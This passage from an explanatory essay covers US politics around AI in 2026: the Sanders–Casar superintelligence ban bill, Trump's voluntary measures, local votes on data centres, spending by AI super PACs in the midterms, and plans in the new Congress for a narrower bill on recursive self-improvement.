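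The ban addresses more of the replacement argument than the sponsors' warnings about uncontrollable machines suggest. It defines superintelligence partly by performance, so it would cover even a perfectly obedient system. Unlike the prohibition in the October 2025 statement, it would not end with a scientific consensus or public vote. But a company could still automate accounting or truck driving with a system built for one job. The bill most directly protects AI researchers, since Casar wants to halt AI that can "develop new AI instead of humans".

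Employees at several AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The campaign groups were less united. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously, but called for "a more measured approach" and didn't endorse the ban.

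### The White House's answer

Trump has mostly responded with voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, a month after his allies' letter asking for mandatory testing, he signed an order that lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported.

By September, Trump was calling AI risk a "HOAX", according to The American Conservative. In the same posts, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT" and blamed "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

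The remark about a strong president is in a way a populist answer to Bannon's question about who decides. The people elected Trump, so he decides. Bannon also wanted the president to act rather than Congress, but Trump doesn't share his view that action is needed. A president can restrain a company only with powers that the law gives him, and Trump has not asked Congress for new ones. He will also leave office, and if superintelligence can't be reversed, as Bannon fears, the public would need protection that lasts beyond his presidency.

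A week later Trump told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," referring to "superintelligence", his new name for AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he was apparently unaware of the word's technical meaning. He was probably promising to encourage AI in general, but Casar attacked him for wanting to encourage what the bill would ban.

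Trump accepted some oversight in the accord of 29 September, under which six companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. This is more than he had offered before, and an auditor could find problems that a company would rather not know about. But no law requires the companies to keep the agreement, and a company under commercial pressure could drop its commitments when they mattered. The accord also gives workers and voters no say in what the companies build.

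### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. That day, voters in dozens of towns and cities also decided whether to restrict data centres, and according to nearly all reports, the restrictions did very well. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gave a lower figure of about 33 out of roughly 45.

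The counts probably differ because the measures varied. Some banned data centres or imposed a moratorium, while others changed zoning or only required official approval. The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the successes are weaker evidence of a national mood than their total suggests.

Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after both campaigned on unease about data centres, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Politico's Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican opponent she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

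### What the industry's money bought

That opponent, Senator Darline Graham, had received $4.8 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network favors light federal rules that override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, favors stricter regulation and has significant backing from Anthropic.

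Leading the Future, the industry group, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races undecided. Public First, the AI safety group, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway, so its win rate is a poor measure of its influence.

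The network's one clear victory came in June, when it spent about $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First had spent about $15 million to support him. Even that victory may not have achieved much, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. It also cost the network a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI's employees protested.

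The candidates did not necessarily adopt their donors' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and told Bloomberg that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

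Public First can cite two winning candidates who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Rutinel's victory is the better evidence because he made AI regulation central to his campaign in a competitive district, whereas Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was always going to win.

### Was it a vote about superintelligence?

Superintelligence was not on any ballot, so any evidence that voters rejected it is indirect. The best evidence is the NBC exit poll, in which two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, between 53% and 57% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

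Cato objects that hardly anyone treated AI as the deciding issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and Gallup found that the subject ranked tenth out of eleven. The exit polls are consistent with this, because a voter can call several issues a major factor but only one the most important. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that AI had risen from 7% to 21% as a priority, though most people still put other issues first.

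The national swing is an even stronger reason to doubt that AI caused the result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats won in many places where AI was hardly an issue. According to Fortune's tally, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for siding with the AI industry, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done noticeably better. Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on regulation. In the three states with published figures, voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote Democratic, but some may already have been Democrats for whom AI was one more reason to be angry.

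The votes on data centres concern a narrower set of issues around AI. Landes reports that the main ones were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Voters in Ohio had some evidence that data centres were raising their bills. The cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26 rose sharply in PJM, the regional power market that includes Ohio, and the market's independent monitor attributed most of the rise to demand from data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers were sharing the cost of the grid. Data centres can therefore raise or lower bills, depending on whether supply keeps up and who pays for new power lines.

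Someone can vote against a data center because it is noisy or may raise her bills, without having any view on the AI being trained there. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The votes would slow the development of superintelligence only if so many places refused data centers that companies couldn't find enough sites anywhere.

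Some towns have now put this one question to their voters, and most of those towns said no. These ballot measures are relevant to the populists' complaint that nobody asked the public about AI.

### The new Congress

Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and other Democrats began planning hearings. Senator Ed Markey joked that his party would print so many subpoenas that technology executives would have to "plant new forests". Democrats can issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, so investigations are the most likely early result. Passing a law is much harder because it takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

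The Sanders–Casar bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will also lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar has already suggested a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. He said on a podcast that it might attract Republicans. The idea has become more urgent since early November, when, Reason reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. The bill would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, since programmers at every laboratory already use AI to write code.

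After Alexandr Wang warned on 22 November about handing society over to AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause and a ban "can't wait until 2027", Common Dreams reported. Sanders called on the new majority to pass both, along with a national moratorium on data centres. The moratorium is in tension with the campaign's defence of local authority, because it would overrule a town that wanted a data centre, much as preemption would overrule a state that wanted an AI law. Cato dislikes the restrictions but thinks local communities should decide, even when they reject data centres.
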